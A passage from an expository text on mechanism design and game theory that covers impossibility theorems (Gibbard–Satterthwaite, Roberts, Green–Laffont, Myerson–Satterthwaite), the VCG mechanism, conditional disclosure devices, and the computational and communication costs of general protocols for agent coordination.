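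It is easy to see why the theorem holds for rules that pick a majority's first choice whenever there is one. Suppose three agents rank three options like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | X | Y | Z |
| **Agent 2** | Y | Z | X |
| **Agent 3** | Z | X | Y |

No option has a majority, so the rule has to pick one in some other way. If it picks X, agent 2 gets its last choice. By claiming to like Z best, agent 2 can give Z a majority and get its second choice instead. Agent 3 can gain from a similar false claim if the rule picks Y, and agent 1 can if it picks Z.

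In *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan derives the general result from Arrow's theorem, which is about rules that combine the agents' rankings into a group ranking. Arrow proved that with three or more options, such a rule must always copy the same agent's ranking if it respects unanimous preferences and orders any two options based only on how the agents order those two. Nisan starts with a rule that picks a single winner and under which no agent can gain by misreporting its ranking, then uses that rule to build a group ranking. To compare two options, he moves both to the top of every agent's ranking and checks which one the rule picks. If the rule weren't a dictatorship, the resulting group ranking would meet Arrow's conditions without always copying the same agent, which is impossible.

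Protocols more elaborate than a vote, such as several rounds of offers, can't avoid the theorem without using chance. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proves that, among protocols that don't use chance, only trivial ones can guarantee every player a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do, for all possible preferences. Drawing a dictator by lot does make honesty best, but every random scheme that makes honesty best and always produces a Pareto optimal outcome is a lottery of this kind.

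Language-model agents can find and exploit the opportunities for manipulation that the theorem predicts. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that knew everyone's preferences and how many places were available. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills as many first choices as it can before looking at second choices, agents that misreported their preferences got better matches, sometimes leaving other agents with worse ones. Under a more complicated mechanism that can also be manipulated, lying often backfired. The experiment couldn't show whether the agents whose lies backfired had misunderstood the rules or reasoned too elaborately about them. Either way, complexity seems a poor defence against agents whose reasoning keeps improving.

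### Payments and the VCG mechanism

A ranking shows which option an agent prefers but not by how much. With money, agents can express the strength of a preference, and a protocol can charge them for getting their way. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is the best-known general protocol for group decisions with money. It works as follows:

1. Each agent reports what every option is worth to it.
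2. The mechanism chooses the option with the highest total value.
3. Each agent pays for the harm that its presence does to the others.

In symbols, if $v_j(b)$ is agent $j$'s reported value for option $b$, and the mechanism chooses $a$, then agent $i$ pays

$$p_i = \max_b \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a)$$

The first term is the most that the others could have had without agent $i$, and the second is what they have now. Suppose agent 1 values option A at 10, while agents 2 and 3 value option B at 6 and 7. The total is 10 for A and 13 for B, so the mechanism chooses B:

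| | Value of A | Value of B | Others' best total without this agent | Others' total under B | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 10 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| **Agent 2** | 0 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| **Agent 3** | 0 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Agent 2 pays 3 for an outcome it values at 6. Any other report above 3 would have the same result, and a report below 3 would make A win. In general, an agent's value minus its payment equals the group's total value minus an amount the agent can't influence. Each agent therefore wants the total to be as high as possible, and honest reports allow the mechanism to maximise it.

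The mechanism accepts any list of options and any values, provided that each agent's payoff is its value minus its payment. Finding the best option can be computationally hard, as the next section discusses. The mechanism guarantees that honesty is optimal, but agents may not recognise this. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), some language models bid truthfully in a VCG auction like Ann and Ben's, but others didn't.

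Roberts' theorem shows how little else is possible. Suppose there are at least three options, each of which can win, and agents may attach any values to them. Then every deterministic mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy must choose the option $a$ that maximises

$$c_a + \sum_i w_i v_i(a)$$

for some fixed weights $w_i$ on the agents and some fixed bonuses $c_a$ for the options. The VCG mechanism has equal weights and no bonuses. A designer could give option A a bonus of 5, so that it beats B by 15 to 13, or count agent 1's values twice, but could not do anything fundamentally different.

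The theorem excludes some attractive goals, such as choosing the option under which the worst-off agent does best. Suppose agent 2 values option X at 5 and option Y at 6. If agent 1 values them at 4 and 3, the worst-off agent gets 4 under X and 3 under Y, so the rule picks X. If agent 1 values them at 10 and 8, the worst-off agent gets 5 under X and 6 under Y, so the rule picks Y. Agent 1's report can affect its payment only by changing which option is chosen. Otherwise, agent 1 could misreport to get the same option for a lower payment. Agent 1 will report truthfully in the first case only if X costs it at most 1 more than Y, and in the second only if X costs it at least 2 more. No payments satisfy both conditions.

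Roberts' theorem assumes that agents may attach any values to the options. Nisan notes that the worst-off rule can be incentive compatible if each agent's preferences are described by a single number, its value for winning. In *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, Mishra and Sen (2010) examine a milder restriction, which limits the values agents can have. They describe a mechanism for two agents, three options and values between 0 and 1 that makes honesty each agent's best strategy but doesn't have Roberts' form. But they prove that, with such limits, a mechanism that treats all options alike must still maximise a weighted total of the agents' values. A bespoke protocol can favour particular options, but the designer of a general protocol doesn't know the options in advance and so has little basis for favouring any.

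### Money that has to leave the group

The VCG mechanism collected 7 from agents 2 and 3. If a seller or a government receives the money, nothing is wasted. But if the three agents are alone and the 7 leaves the group, they keep only 6 of the 13 that B is worth, which is less than the 10 they would have had by choosing A without asking anybody.

Returning the payments to the agents would give them new reasons to lie. If they shared the 7 in payments equally, each would receive 2.33. Agent 1, who pays nothing, could then raise its report for A from 10 to 12.99. B would still win, but the payments would rise to 12.98, and agent 1 would receive 4.33.

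The Green–Laffont theorem shows that no refund scheme fully solves the problem, because no mechanism can simultaneously make honesty a dominant strategy, always choose the option with the highest total value, and always balance its budget. *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Laffont and Maskin, 1980) credits different proofs to Green and Laffont, to Hurwicz, and to Walker.

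The example with three agents is enough to show why. As Nisan explains, honesty and efficiency together determine each agent's payment, except for a term that depends only on the others' reports. When we add up the three payments, it follows that the budget balances only if the group's highest total, $W$, is a sum of three terms that each ignore one agent. Now let each agent's value for its preferred option be either the figure above or 0, which gives eight cases. Add up $W$ for the cases in which one or all three agents have a positive value, and subtract $W$ for the cases in which none or two do:

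$$(10 + 6 + 7 + 13) - (0 + 10 + 10 + 13) = 3$$

A term that doesn't depend on agent 1's figure has the same value whether that figure is 10 or 0. Each bracket contains one of these cases, so the term cancels out. The other two terms cancel out in the same way. If the budget always balanced, the answer would have to be 0.

This theorem requires a sufficiently varied class of preferences, and Laffont and Maskin discuss one that isn't varied enough. Suppose at least three agents choose the size $K$ of a park, and agent $i$ values it at $\theta_i K - K^2/2$, where only the agent knows $\theta_i$. With $n$ agents, the highest total value is $(\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_n)^2/2n$. When this is multiplied out, each term involves at most two agents' numbers and so leaves out at least one agent's number, which allows the budget to balance. Laffont and Maskin found that several other formulas don't allow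 this, and conjectured that the quadratic one is the only nontrivial exception.

Partial refunds are possible if each agent's refund doesn't depend on its own report. One scheme gives each agent a third of the least the mechanism could have collected given the other two agents' reports. If everybody knows which option each agent favours, agent 1 gets nothing, agent 2 gets 1 and agent 3 gets 1.33, so 4.67 still leaves the group. *On Optimal Linear Redistribution of VCG Payments in Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2008) studies how to return as much as possible in the worst case, which requires no information about how likely different values are. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (2026) uses a similar worst-case measure for decisions about public projects.

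### Two agents lying together

The VCG mechanism protects against a single liar but not against two who cooperate. Suppose agents 2 and 3 both report 20 for B. Without agent 2, the others would still have chosen B, because agent 3's 20 exceeds agent 1's 10. Agent 2 therefore doesn't change the outcome and pays nothing, and the same is true of agent 3. They get B for free, whereas they would have paid 3 and 4 if they had reported honestly.

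They don't need a contract to keep the agreement, because neither can gain by breaking it while the other reports 20. The lie can also change the decision. If B were worth only 1 to each of them, they would still get it for free, and the group would get a total value of 2 instead of the 10 that A is worth. An agent that can register under two names can do this without a partner, which makes the weakness more serious for software agents.

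Changing the payments can't fix this in general. Laffont and Maskin prove that for a broad class of decisions about quantities, if even one pair of agents may collude, no efficient mechanism makes honesty best both for that pair and for each agent acting alone. They add that small groups in a large population seldom have much to gain by lying, so they may not organise if organising is costly. This offers little reassurance when there are only three agents in total.

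### Trade between two agents

Suppose a seller values a bicycle at 40 and a potential buyer values it at 60, and each knows only its own value. In the VCG mechanism for trade, the buyer pays the seller's value, 40, and the seller receives the buyer's value, 60, so somebody else has to provide the missing 20. The shortfall arises because the mechanism rewards each side's honesty with the whole gain from trade, giving out 40 in total when the trade creates only 20.

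Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that the difficulty remains even if honesty only has to be best on average, when the other side is honest too and both have correct beliefs about which values are likely. No mechanism can meet this weaker requirement, produce a trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, run without outside money and be voluntary. "Voluntary" means that neither side expects to lose by taking part once it knows its own value.

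If each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, an outsider would have to contribute at least 16.7 on average, which is the entire expected gain from trade. Without that subsidy, the best possible mechanism produces a trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. A simple bargaining game achieves this. Each side names a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for 25 plus two-thirds of its value, and the buyer offers 8.3 plus two-thirds of its own. If the seller's value is 40 and the buyer's is 60, the seller asks for 51.7 and the buyer offers 48.3, so they don't trade. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades but lose only 16% of the possible gain, because the missed trades are the ones with the least to gain.

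Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that the seller's and buyer's ranges of values overlap and that every value within them is possible. They give an example where the second condition fails. The seller's value is either 1 or 4, and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Trade is worthwhile only if the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, so a fixed price of 2, which either side may refuse, always gives the efficient result. If the values in between have even a small probability, no protocol that meets their conditions can guarantee efficiency.

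Public projects have a similar problem. If a bridge costs 10 and two people value it at 8 each, the VCG mechanism charges each of them 2, which leaves 6 of the cost uncovered. Nisan shows that no mechanism can recover the cost if it makes honesty everyone's best strategy, builds the bridge exactly when it is worthwhile, and never leaves anyone worse off.

### What the escapes cost

Designers can get around these theorems by relaxing some of their requirements. Assuming a narrower range of preferences can work very well, as the median rule and the fixed price of 2 show, but it makes the protocol less general, and the designer has to know that the assumption is true. Sometimes a different assumption about preferences also helps. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that the result for trade depends on payoffs being simply value plus or minus money. For example, two agents can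 trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse.

Another way around this limit is to use agents' shared beliefs about each other's types. *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, showed that a mechanism can balance its budget if these beliefs meet a certain condition. In their mechanism, an agent's reward depends on the average effect of its report on the others, calculated from the shared beliefs. The other agents can pay for this reward without affecting their own incentives, because their reports don't influence it.

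For the bicycle, the buyer gets the item if its reported value $b$ is higher than the seller's reported value $s$. Whether or not they trade, the buyer pays the seller

$$25 + \frac{b^2 - s^2}{200}$$

The term $b^2/200$ is the average value that sellers give up if the buyer reports $b$. Each side does best by reporting honestly if the other does, every worthwhile trade happens, and nobody else has to contribute money. But a buyer who has no use for the bicycle still pays 8.3 on average. Buyers with values below about 41 and sellers with values above about 59 expect to lose, so they would refuse to take part.

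They would all have agreed before learning their own values, when each side could expect to gain 8.3. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, describes the same pattern for this mechanism in decisions about public goods. That might suit a metaprotocol, since agents could commit to it before they know which problems they will face. But the mechanism needs accurate beliefs about each problem, and these are hardest to get for unfamiliar problems. If a buyer who values the bicycle at 20 learns that the seller's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50, the formula above makes it profitable for the buyer to report 40. The buyer would then sometimes take the bicycle from a seller who values it more.

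Agents can also accept an approximately efficient result, as in the bargaining game, where 16% of the gain is lost. *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* (Gresik and Satterthwaite, 1989) shows that under some mechanisms, this loss shrinks as the number of traders grows. That doesn't help in a dispute between two countries.

### Proving a type instead of reporting it

The four theorems concern agents that can state their types but cannot prove them. If the seller and the buyer could prove their values of 40 and 60, they could trade at 50 without payments that reward honesty. But neither wants to reveal their value first, because a buyer who has seen proof that the seller's value is 40 may offer only 41.

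*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies devices that solve this problem by making disclosure conditional. Each agent submits a device that chooses the agent's action and which other agents learn its type, depending on the devices they submit. An agent can keep its type secret but can't prove a false one. For example, the seller's device could reveal the seller's value only to a buyer whose device would reveal the buyer's value and then pay the midpoint of the two.

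They prove a folk theorem for such devices. Agents can reach any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, provided that each agent, knowing its own type, expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it. These include efficient payoffs that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem would otherwise rule out. An earlier theorem by Forges, for devices that can't disclose information, allowed only incentive-compatible payoffs. The new result doesn't need that restriction because no one has to trust what an agent says about its type.

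As in Kalai and colleagues' proof, matching devices carry out an agreed plan and punish any player who submits a different device. Here the devices also disclose their players' types to one another but not to the deviator, who might otherwise avoid the worst of the punishment.

Being able to prove one's type unconditionally is sometimes enough, because others may assume the worst of an agent that stays silent. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a conflict in which it isn't enough. A country makes a rival an offer over a disputed territory without knowing whether the rival's army is strong or weak. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point in the rival's defences.

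Suppose the territory is worth 1, a strong army would win a war 70% of the time and a weak one 30%, and war costs each side 0.1. A strong country would then accept 0.6 and a weak one 0.2. If the first country thinks the chance that its opponent is strong is below two-thirds, it does best to offer 0.2, and a strong opponent goes to war. The strong country expects 0.6 from the war and would be offered 0.6 if it admitted inspectors, so admitting them would expose its weak point for no gain. With conditional devices, the strong country could disclose its information only if the first country has committed to offer 0.7 and leave the weak point alone. The first country would keep 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it could expect from war.

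DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how programs could implement such devices without being identical. They extend Oesterheld's simulating program to also check whether the other programs would disclose their types, and use shared random numbers to make the simulations end. If each program has a 1% chance of skipping its checks, a deviator can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

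The requirements are demanding because agents must be able to prove their types, bind themselves to their devices, and inspect each other's devices. Publishing a device's code can also reveal an agent's private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from the code that contains its secrets. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak something. They wrote in 2023 that no existing AI system or human institution had the necessary transparency and ability to commit. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their strategies or source code, and that different implementations of commitments may be incompatible.

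Simple trading programs probably come closest to meeting the requirements. If a program's valuation is a readable formula and secure hardware can confirm which code is running, another program can check both. States can partly meet them, because inspectors can count missiles but can't measure how much a government wants a territory. Ann and Ben can't prove what an afternoon with the machine is worth to them. Agents built on large neural networks are also poor candidates now, because their preferences and commitments may be implicit in billions of parameters. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents trained by different developers could read each other's commitments unless the developers coordinated.

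Even agents that meet every requirement can fail to cooperate if their devices have different plans. In *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, DiGiovanni and Clifton list miscoordination as a separate cause of conflict that neither commitment nor disclosure removes. Once the seller and buyer have proved that they value the bicycle at 40 and 60, any price in between would benefit both. But if the seller's device requires a price of 55 and the buyer's requires 45, each treats the other as deviating, and the seller keeps the bicycle.

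## How much computation and communication a general protocol needs

The mediator's job in the unifying theorem is easy once it has an equilibrium $s^*$ and a better outcome $a$, but finding them may be much harder. In general, running a protocol requires describing the problem, finding a good joint plan, checking that agents will follow it, and exchanging messages. Any one of these can make a protocol impossible to run, even if the other three are easy.

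### Describing the problem

The most general description of a game is a table with every agent's payoff for every outcome. If $n$ agents have two actions each, there are $2^n$ outcomes and the table holds $n \times 2^n$ numbers, which is 10,240 for ten agents and about 32 billion for thirty. With $m$ actions each, the count is $n \times m^n$, as *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) notes, so a table for ten agents with ten actions each holds 100 billion numbers.

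Many games have shorter descriptions. If each agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games with each of the others, a game with thirty agents can be described by a table of eight numbers for each of the 435 pairs, or 3,480 numbers in total. If each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of three neighbours, 480 numbers are enough.

Short descriptions make a protocol less general. The pairwise format, for example, can't describe a game in which a bridge gets built only if at least twenty of the thirty agents contribute. A short description may also leave the protocol needing as much computation and communication as before. Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient (polynomial-time) if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. An algorithm that is efficient for payoff tables may therefore still need billions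 of steps for thirty agents, even if a description of their game fits on one page.

### Finding a joint plan

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, possibly a mixed one, but the proof doesn't give a fast way to find it. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that finding one is PPAD-complete even with two players, according to *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026). *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) defines PPAD through a problem called End-of-Line, which is like searching numbered rooms joined into corridors, with a rule that gives the next and previous room for any room number. You start at one end of a corridor and have to find another end, which must exist. If room numbers have 50 binary digits, the corridor may run through $2^{50}$ rooms, about a quadrillion. A fast method for finding equilibria would also solve every problem in PPAD quickly, and nobody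 knows one. The standard method for two players, the Lemke–Howson algorithm, takes exponential time on some games, as *Strategies for quantum-enabled Bitcoin miners* (2026) explains.

Agents might settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives the best polynomial-time guarantee for two players, an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.31. This standard is loose enough to allow outcomes that players would abandon. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 4, for example, a player who gains 1 by betraying a cooperator gains only 0.25 after scaling, so mutual cooperation counts as an approximate equilibrium.

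Tighter approximations take much longer. A classic algorithm for games with $N$ actions per player takes time of about $N^{\log N/\varepsilon^2}$, and *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) shows, with a proof that GPT-5.6 found, that this is close to the best possible under standard conjectures about PPAD. For $N = 1{,}000$, $N^{\log N}$ alone is more than $10^{20}$. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves under a similar conjecture that for any $\varepsilon$ below 1 (at $\varepsilon = 1$, any behaviour would qualify), polynomial time isn't enough once there are enough players. The paper also cites a proof that finding a close approximation is PPAD-hard even if each agent has two actions and interacts with only three others.

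A protocol meant to add value needs a good equilibrium, and finding the best one is NP-hard. The usual proof turns a logical formula into a game that always has one poor equilibrium, and has a better one only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Agents stuck in a bad equilibrium would want to know whether the game has another one, but even deciding that is NP-complete.

The problem gets easier if a trusted device can draw an outcome by lottery and privately tell each agent its part. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if every agent does best by obeying. In Chicken, let $p$ be the probability that the device tells the row driver to swerve and the column driver to dare, and $q$ the probability that it tells both to swerve. When told to swerve, the row driver does 10 better by obeying if the other dares, and 2 worse if the other swerves. The row driver therefore obeys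 if

$$10p \ge 2q$$

The other conditions and the drivers' average payoff are also linear in the probabilities, so linear programming can find the best correlated equilibrium. For ten agents with two actions each, the program has 1,024 unknown probabilities and 20 conditions like this one. For thirty agents, it has only 60 such conditions but over a billion unknowns.

A short description of the game doesn't always shorten this calculation. Suppose thirty agents each choose one of two radio channels, and an agent's payoff is the number of its neighbours on the other channel. A list of who neighbours whom is enough to describe the game. The arrangement that separates the most neighbouring pairs is an equilibrium, because any switch that helped an agent would separate even more. Finding the best equilibrium, correlated or not, is therefore as hard as finding this arrangement, which is the NP-hard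 maximum cut problem, even though the agents' interests hardly conflict. The agents can easily find *some* equilibrium, however, by switching channels one at a time whenever a switch helps the agent making it. Each switch separates at least one more pair, so they finish within 435 switches, and by then they have separated at least half of all neighbouring pairs.

### Checking that agents will follow it

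Once the agents have a plan and a payoff table, they can easily check that no one would gain by deviating. If thirty agents have two actions each and the plan doesn't involve randomisation, the check takes thirty comparisons. Private information adds many more. With two agents and ten possible types each, a designer who wants honesty to be each agent's best choice, whatever the other reports, must make 1,800 comparisons.

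The VCG mechanism makes this check unnecessary, because a theorem guarantees honesty for every problem the mechanism accepts. But the theorem requires the mechanism to find the option with the highest total value, which may be too hard to compute. In an auction of thirty machines, a bidder may attach a different value to each of more than a billion combinations of machines.

Replacing the exact calculation with an approximation can remove the incentive to be honest. Suppose Ann values machine X at 8, Ben values machine Y at 7, and Cara values the pair at 10 but has no use for one alone. The best allocation gives X to Ann and Y to Ben, for a total value of 15. Under exact VCG, Ann pays 3, because the others would have had 10 without her and now have 7, so she gains 5.

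Now suppose the mechanism saves time by serving the highest bidder first. If everybody is honest, Cara gets both machines and Ann gets nothing. But if Ann claims that X is worth 11 to her, she gets X, Ben gets Y, and by the same formula she pays 3 and gains 5. Cara also has a reason to lie, because if she wins honestly, she pays 15, the value that Ann and Ben lose, for a pair worth 10 to her.

VCG payments make each agent want the highest possible total value. An approximate mechanism may miss that total even when every agent is honest, and then an agent can gain by lying to steer the mechanism to a better allocation. In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, Nisan and Ronen (2011) prove that essentially all reasonable approximations for combinatorial auctions have this flaw. They propose letting agents suggest improvements to the algorithm's result. An agent could then bid honestly and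 point out the better allocation, but would have to find it first.

Another remedy is to optimise exactly over fewer options. If the owner sells the machines only as a pair, Cara wins and pays 8. Nobody gains by lying, but the total is 10 instead of 15. The loss can be far greater with more items. If a hundred bidders each want a different item, and all value their items equally, selling all the items as one lot achieves 1% of the possible value.

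Nobody knows how much of this loss is unavoidable. *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (2026) reports that for $m$ items, the best known deterministic mechanisms that keep bidders honest have guarantees nearly $\sqrt{m}$ times worse than those of algorithms that ignore incentives. Researchers have proved only in restricted settings that a gap must exist.

A selecting metaprotocol could instead have a computer design a new mechanism for each problem, as Conitzer and Sandholm proposed. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, describes how the difficulty of this automated mechanism design varies with what the mechanism may do. The results below assume a fixed number of agents and a full list of their possible types and of the outcomes:

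| What the mechanism may use | Finding the best one |
|---|---|
| Lotteries | Linear programming |
| Neither lotteries nor payments | NP-hard, even if only one agent has private information |
| Payments that may leave the group without counting as a loss | Easy, using VCG |
| Payments that must stay in the group, but no lotteries | Unknown |

Conitzer first posed the question in the last row in 2015. It matters for groups of agents with no outsider to receive their payments.

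Lotteries make a mechanism easier to compute because they replace all-or-nothing choices with probabilities. With two agents, ten types each and three outcomes, a mechanism without lotteries has to assign an outcome to each of 100 combinations of types. There are $3^{100}$ ways to do this, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. A mechanism with lotteries has 300 probabilities, and the conditions for honesty are linear in them, so a linear program can find them. But ten agents with ten types each have ten billion combinations of types, which makes even the linear program impractical.

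The problem can also get harder when one agent's information affects another's value, as when bidders for an oil field have each run their own tests. In *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence*, Loiseau, Mauras and Xu (2026) prove that finding the truthful mechanism with the best guarantee for such auctions is NP-hard in general, but they give efficient algorithms for some special cases.

### Disarmament and token games

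Protocols that change a game also have to search for a suitable change. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that it is NP-hard in general to determine whether players can reach a good outcome by giving up actions in turn. Giving up actions, or disarmament, can also serve as a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI of this kind is NP-complete, even with two players when only one disarms. Two players with 20 actions each could give up about a trillion different combinations of actions.

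Even checking that a proposed disarmament is an SPI may be hard, because the players usually have to determine whether the new game is isomorphic to the old one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that this is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for graph isomorphism, though most researchers doubt that it is NP-hard.

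Token games are much easier to plan. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a linear program that finds the best token game with payments. Its unknowns are the numbers $m_i$ and $b_i$ in each player's conversion formula. The program maximises the total gain over all the outcomes of the reduced game, under three kinds of condition:

- no $m_i$ is negative
- no player's payoff falls in any outcome
- no outcome's new total exceeds the highest total in the original game

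For Chicken with Concede, this makes four unknowns and 14 conditions. The only solution is $m = 0.5$ and $b = 2.5$ for both drivers, which gives the token game described earlier.

Token games are easier partly because the players label the tokens with the old actions, so they don't have to search for a copy of the old game inside the new one. Lotteries or payments also help, because they let the players adjust the new payoffs continuously. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study token games without lotteries or payments, where each combination of tokens must lead to one fixed outcome of the original game. Their algorithm for these games is efficient for any fixed number of players, but the problem becomes NP-complete when the input lists only the payoffs that aren't zero. The proof uses the problem of colouring a map-like network with three colours so that no neighbours match, which also consists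 of all-or-nothing choices.

Transparency can also reduce the computation needed. If all players can prove what they would have done by default, they can agree to replace any bad outcome directly. An SPI then exists whenever some possible default outcome allows a Pareto improvement, which is easy to check. If only one player can do this, finding an SPI is NP-hard, and it isn't clear that players can check a proposed one quickly, because every possible way of matching the actions must be an improvement.

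### Exchanging messages

The results so far are for a single computer that has all the payoffs. If each agent knows only its own payoffs, the agents also have to communicate, and communication complexity counts the bits they must exchange. *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) recounts two early results. Two players with $n$ actions each need on the order of $n^2$ bits to find an equilibrium in which neither randomises, roughly as many as it takes to send an $n \times n$ table of zeros and ones. With $s$ players, finding an exact equilibrium takes on the order of $2^s$ bits. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that finding an approximate equilibrium also takes a number of bits exponential in the number of players, even when a small fraction of the players may behave arbitrarily.

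Unlike the results about PPAD and NP, these bounds don't depend on unproved assumptions, and faster computers can't get around them. But they apply only to protocols that must find an equilibrium in an arbitrary game. Ann and Ben's original auction, which doesn't have to do this, takes only one number from each bidder.

A coordinator that already knows everything can often greatly reduce the communication needed. In *Coordination Complexity*, Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2018) define the title term as the length of the shortest message that a fully informed coordinator can broadcast so that agents reach a nearly optimal result when each combines the message with its own information. Their main example is matching $n$ agents to $k$ types of goods in limited supply, where each agent knows only which goods it would accept.

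Telling each of a million drivers ($n$) which of 100 charging stations ($k$) to use takes about $n \log_2 k$ bits, or 6.6 million. Cummings and colleagues show that a broadcast of order $k \log(nk)$ bits is enough, which here is about 2,700 bits times a constant. The coordinator broadcasts something like a price for each station, and each driver picks the acceptable station that offers the best value.

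Prices alone don't work because they can leave options tied. If 100 drivers accept either of two stations with 50 places each, the prices will be equal, and all the drivers may go to the same station. Cummings and colleagues therefore add a small penalty for choosing one option with certainty. Each driver's best choice is then to pick each station with probability one half. On average, about 96 of the 100 drivers find a place, and the proportion left without one shrinks as the stations get larger.

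No method can do much better than this. A protocol that always achieves at least $1/\rho$ of the best result needs a broadcast of order at least $k/\rho^4$. If every good is unique, the bound is $n/\rho^4$, so the message has to grow in proportion to the number of agents. In the proof, each agent would accept several goods, but only one of them is in low demand. Agents can't identify that good from their own information, so the broadcast has to include separate information for each agent.

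Short broadcasts also depend on the problem's structure, because the price method needs both the total benefit and the shared limits to be sums of separate contributions from each agent. Cummings and colleagues cite an earlier result for a market without this structure, where the message had to grow with the number of buyers. Cummings and colleagues also assume that the agents follow instructions. A metaprotocol with a coordinator would still have to collect the agents' information and give them reasons to report it honestly.

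### Hard cases and typical cases

Complexity results usually describe the worst case, and the problems agents face may be easier. Sauerberg and Oesterheld provide some evidence for this. Finding safe Pareto improvements for delegates with changed goals is NP-complete, but a simple depth-first search solved the problem in their random games. The main run, which also covered the other types of commitment, took about 17 hours on a laptop, or less than a fifth of a second per game.

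However, those games had at most nine actions per player, partly because larger games would have taken too long. Random payoffs also probably make this kind of search easier, since the search can quickly drop most attempts to match actions because they make some player worse off. In games with many similar actions, it would have more possibilities left to check.

Structure can make even large problems easy. If raising the price of one item never makes bidders want less of another, an auctioneer can find the best allocation exactly with little communication, so VCG works as intended. But a designer has to know that the problem has this structure, and the designer of a general protocol often won't.

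The assumptions behind the hardness results have also become less secure, though with little practical effect so far. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released algorithms that disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a basic logic problem with $n$ variables takes time exponential in $n$. Many precise lower bounds had relied on it. The exponent in the new algorithms' running time is of order $n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which for a million variables is still about 97% of $n$, ignoring constants. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the old bounds still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. NP-hardness does not depend on the disproved hypothesis, and Deng and colleagues note that their conjecture about PPAD already allows for savings of this size.

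A better objection to relying on typical cases is that self-interested agents choose what they submit. A mechanism that works well on honest reports may do badly on the reports that agents have reason to make, as Ann's bid of 11 shows. Agents may even be able to produce hard problems on purpose. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several papers that base the hardness of finding Nash equilibria on cryptographic assumptions. Cryptography requires problems that are hard when generated at random, so if those assumptions hold, an agent could generate games that no known method solves in reasonable time.

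A protocol can have a time limit, after which the agents go back to the default. This works well when all the agents want an agreement. But a driver who expects to win at Chicken prefers the default to a coin toss, and could add pointless actions to the description so that time runs out. The protocol therefore also needs to limit the length of the description each agent submits, which excludes some honest agents with complicated problems.

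## How agents can agree on a protocol

Most of the protocols described so far work only if every agent uses the same one. Two drivers who adopt different token games, or two programs that require different contracts, end up with the default outcome. So the agents have to agree to use a metaprotocol before it can help, and this may recreate the problem they wanted it to solve.

### The regress argument

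The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. Agents facing a coordination problem need a protocol to reach a good outcome reliably.
2. Several protocols would do, but each works only if all the agents use the same one.
3. Choosing a protocol is therefore another coordination problem.
4. The agents need a further protocol to make that choice, then another to choose that one, and so on.
5. Since nobody can run an endless series of protocols, agents can never coordinate reliably.

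The conclusion is false, since drivers in most places keep to the same side of the road. The opening premise is wrong because agents can coordinate without a protocol if they already expect the same thing of one another. Agents that meet often can learn what to expect, as in the left-or-right game described earlier. But the argument does show that some of the agreement a metaprotocol depends on has to come from elsewhere.

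Agents often agree on a protocol because they share a default. Two language-model agents that have never met can write to each other in English over an ordinary web connection without negotiating first. However, a default for choosing protocols can also determine who gains. If, by custom, the agent that makes contact first picks the protocol, a driver in Chicken who gets to pick would choose a rule under which it dares and the other swerves, earning 5 points to the other's 1. Both drivers would hurry to make contact, and if their messages crossed, they would conflict over who picks.

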